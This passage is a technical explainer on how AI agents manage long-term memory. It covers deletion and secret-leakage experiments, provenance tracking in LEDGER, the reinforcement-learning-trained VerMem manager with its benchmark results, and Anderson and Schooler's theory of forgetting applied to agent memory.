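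Chen and colleagues tested deletion on 50 histories. When they deleted a code only from the raw messages, attackers could still recover it from the key facts in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, about as often as with no deletion. Deleting a code from the messages doesn't change a summary already written from them. Leaks fell to zero when the researchers summarised again from the cleaned messages, deleted the code everywhere, or replaced it everywhere with a redaction marker. They checked only for exact codes, so they would have missed a paraphrased secret left in a summary.

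The software needs to know where derived copies came from to find them. LEDGER stores the source of every fact. When asked to forget something, it erases the current and past values and leaves a tombstone, a record that something was deleted, without the deleted value. The version that also keeps raw conversation removes any message that was a source of the value or mentions it. No deleted value reached the answering model in tests where users only described what to forget. A developer would still have to clear earlier backups, cached replies and run logs separately.

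The word "delete" can also be misleading. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, deleting an entry closes its time intervals but leaves the data in storage. This is suitable for a cancelled trip, but not for a passport number that must be erased.

### Training a model to manage memory

Developers can also train a model to make these decisions. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VerMem, which has three operations for long-term memory. Adding creates an entry with its source, and the software rejects text that is empty, unsupported or a duplicate of an active entry. Updating writes a new version and keeps the old one. Deleting hides an entry from ordinary searches but keeps its content and the reason for deletion. Four more operations control what is in the context window.

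The model first learns from 32,000 examples of valid decisions, including decisions to do nothing. It then practises by reinforcement learning, in which it makes eight attempts at each task and receives credit for each memory command:

$$A = A_{\text{local}} + A_{\text{global}} - c.$$

$A_{\text{local}}$ compares a judge's rating of that command with ratings of other commands of the same type. $A_{\text{global}}$ compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the task. The penalty $c$ applies to violations such as an unjustified deletion. The agent can therefore lose credit for a bad deletion even if it later succeeds.

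| Average score on five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory manager | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| AgeMem, an earlier trained manager | 42.0 | 54.3 |
| VerMem without the judges' feedback | 41.8 | 53.6 |
| VerMem | 48.0 | 59.9 |

VerMem outperformed AgeMem only when it had the judges' feedback, so its advantage seems to come from better training signals rather than its set of operations. It was trained only on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, but it also improved on household and science tasks. These results provide little evidence about long-term forgetting, because the memory was emptied after every task, none of the tests involved private or conflicting content, and no experiment isolated the effect of deletion. VerMem's form of deletion also wouldn't satisfy a request to forget.

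### The odds of needing a memory

In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler proposed that human forgetting is a sensible response to the world. In their account, the availability of a memory follows the odds that the person will need it now. These odds depend on how the memory has been used and on the present situation:

$$\text{odds of need} = \text{odds from past use} \times \frac{P(\text{situation}\mid\text{needed})}{P(\text{situation}\mid\text{not needed})}$$

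Anderson and Schooler examined newspaper headlines, speech to children and the senders of Anderson's email. In all three, a word or name was more likely to appear again if it had appeared often and recently. The odds fell steeply at first and then more slowly as time passed since its last appearance, much as human memory fades.

Some agent memories follow a similar principle. Xiong and colleagues, for example, delete records that the agent has rarely retrieved. This rule could wrongly delete the traveller's "never flights" if she travels by plane or train only once a year. Anderson later used a formula that scores past use as $\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}$, where $t_j$ is the number of days since use $j$. A prohibition used once, 365 days ago, scores 0.05. A seat preference used weekly for the past ten weeks scores 1.90, about 36 times as much.

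In people, the second factor, the current situation, can bring back a memory with a low score. Someone about to book a flight may suddenly remember an old ear operation. An agent that has deleted the rule can't recall it, even when it becomes relevant. Anderson and Schooler's theory is about how available a memory should be, not whether to delete it.

Past use also doesn't measure how much harm forgetting would do, so a user or developer has to supply that information. If breaking the rule is more than about 36 times as harmful as forgetting the seat preference, the rule deserves the higher priority even before she mentions travel. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, deleting rarely retrieved records lowered accuracy by less than two points, but an average can hide the loss of one vital rule.

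Limiting the memory's size can have the same effect. Spencer tested a memory in which a model removed low-priority entries to stay under a fixed size limit. Recall of facts from the earliest period fell from 96% after three weeks of history to 72% after nine. Unless the developer exempted it, a prohibition needed only once a year would have to survive about 50 weeks of such removals between uses.
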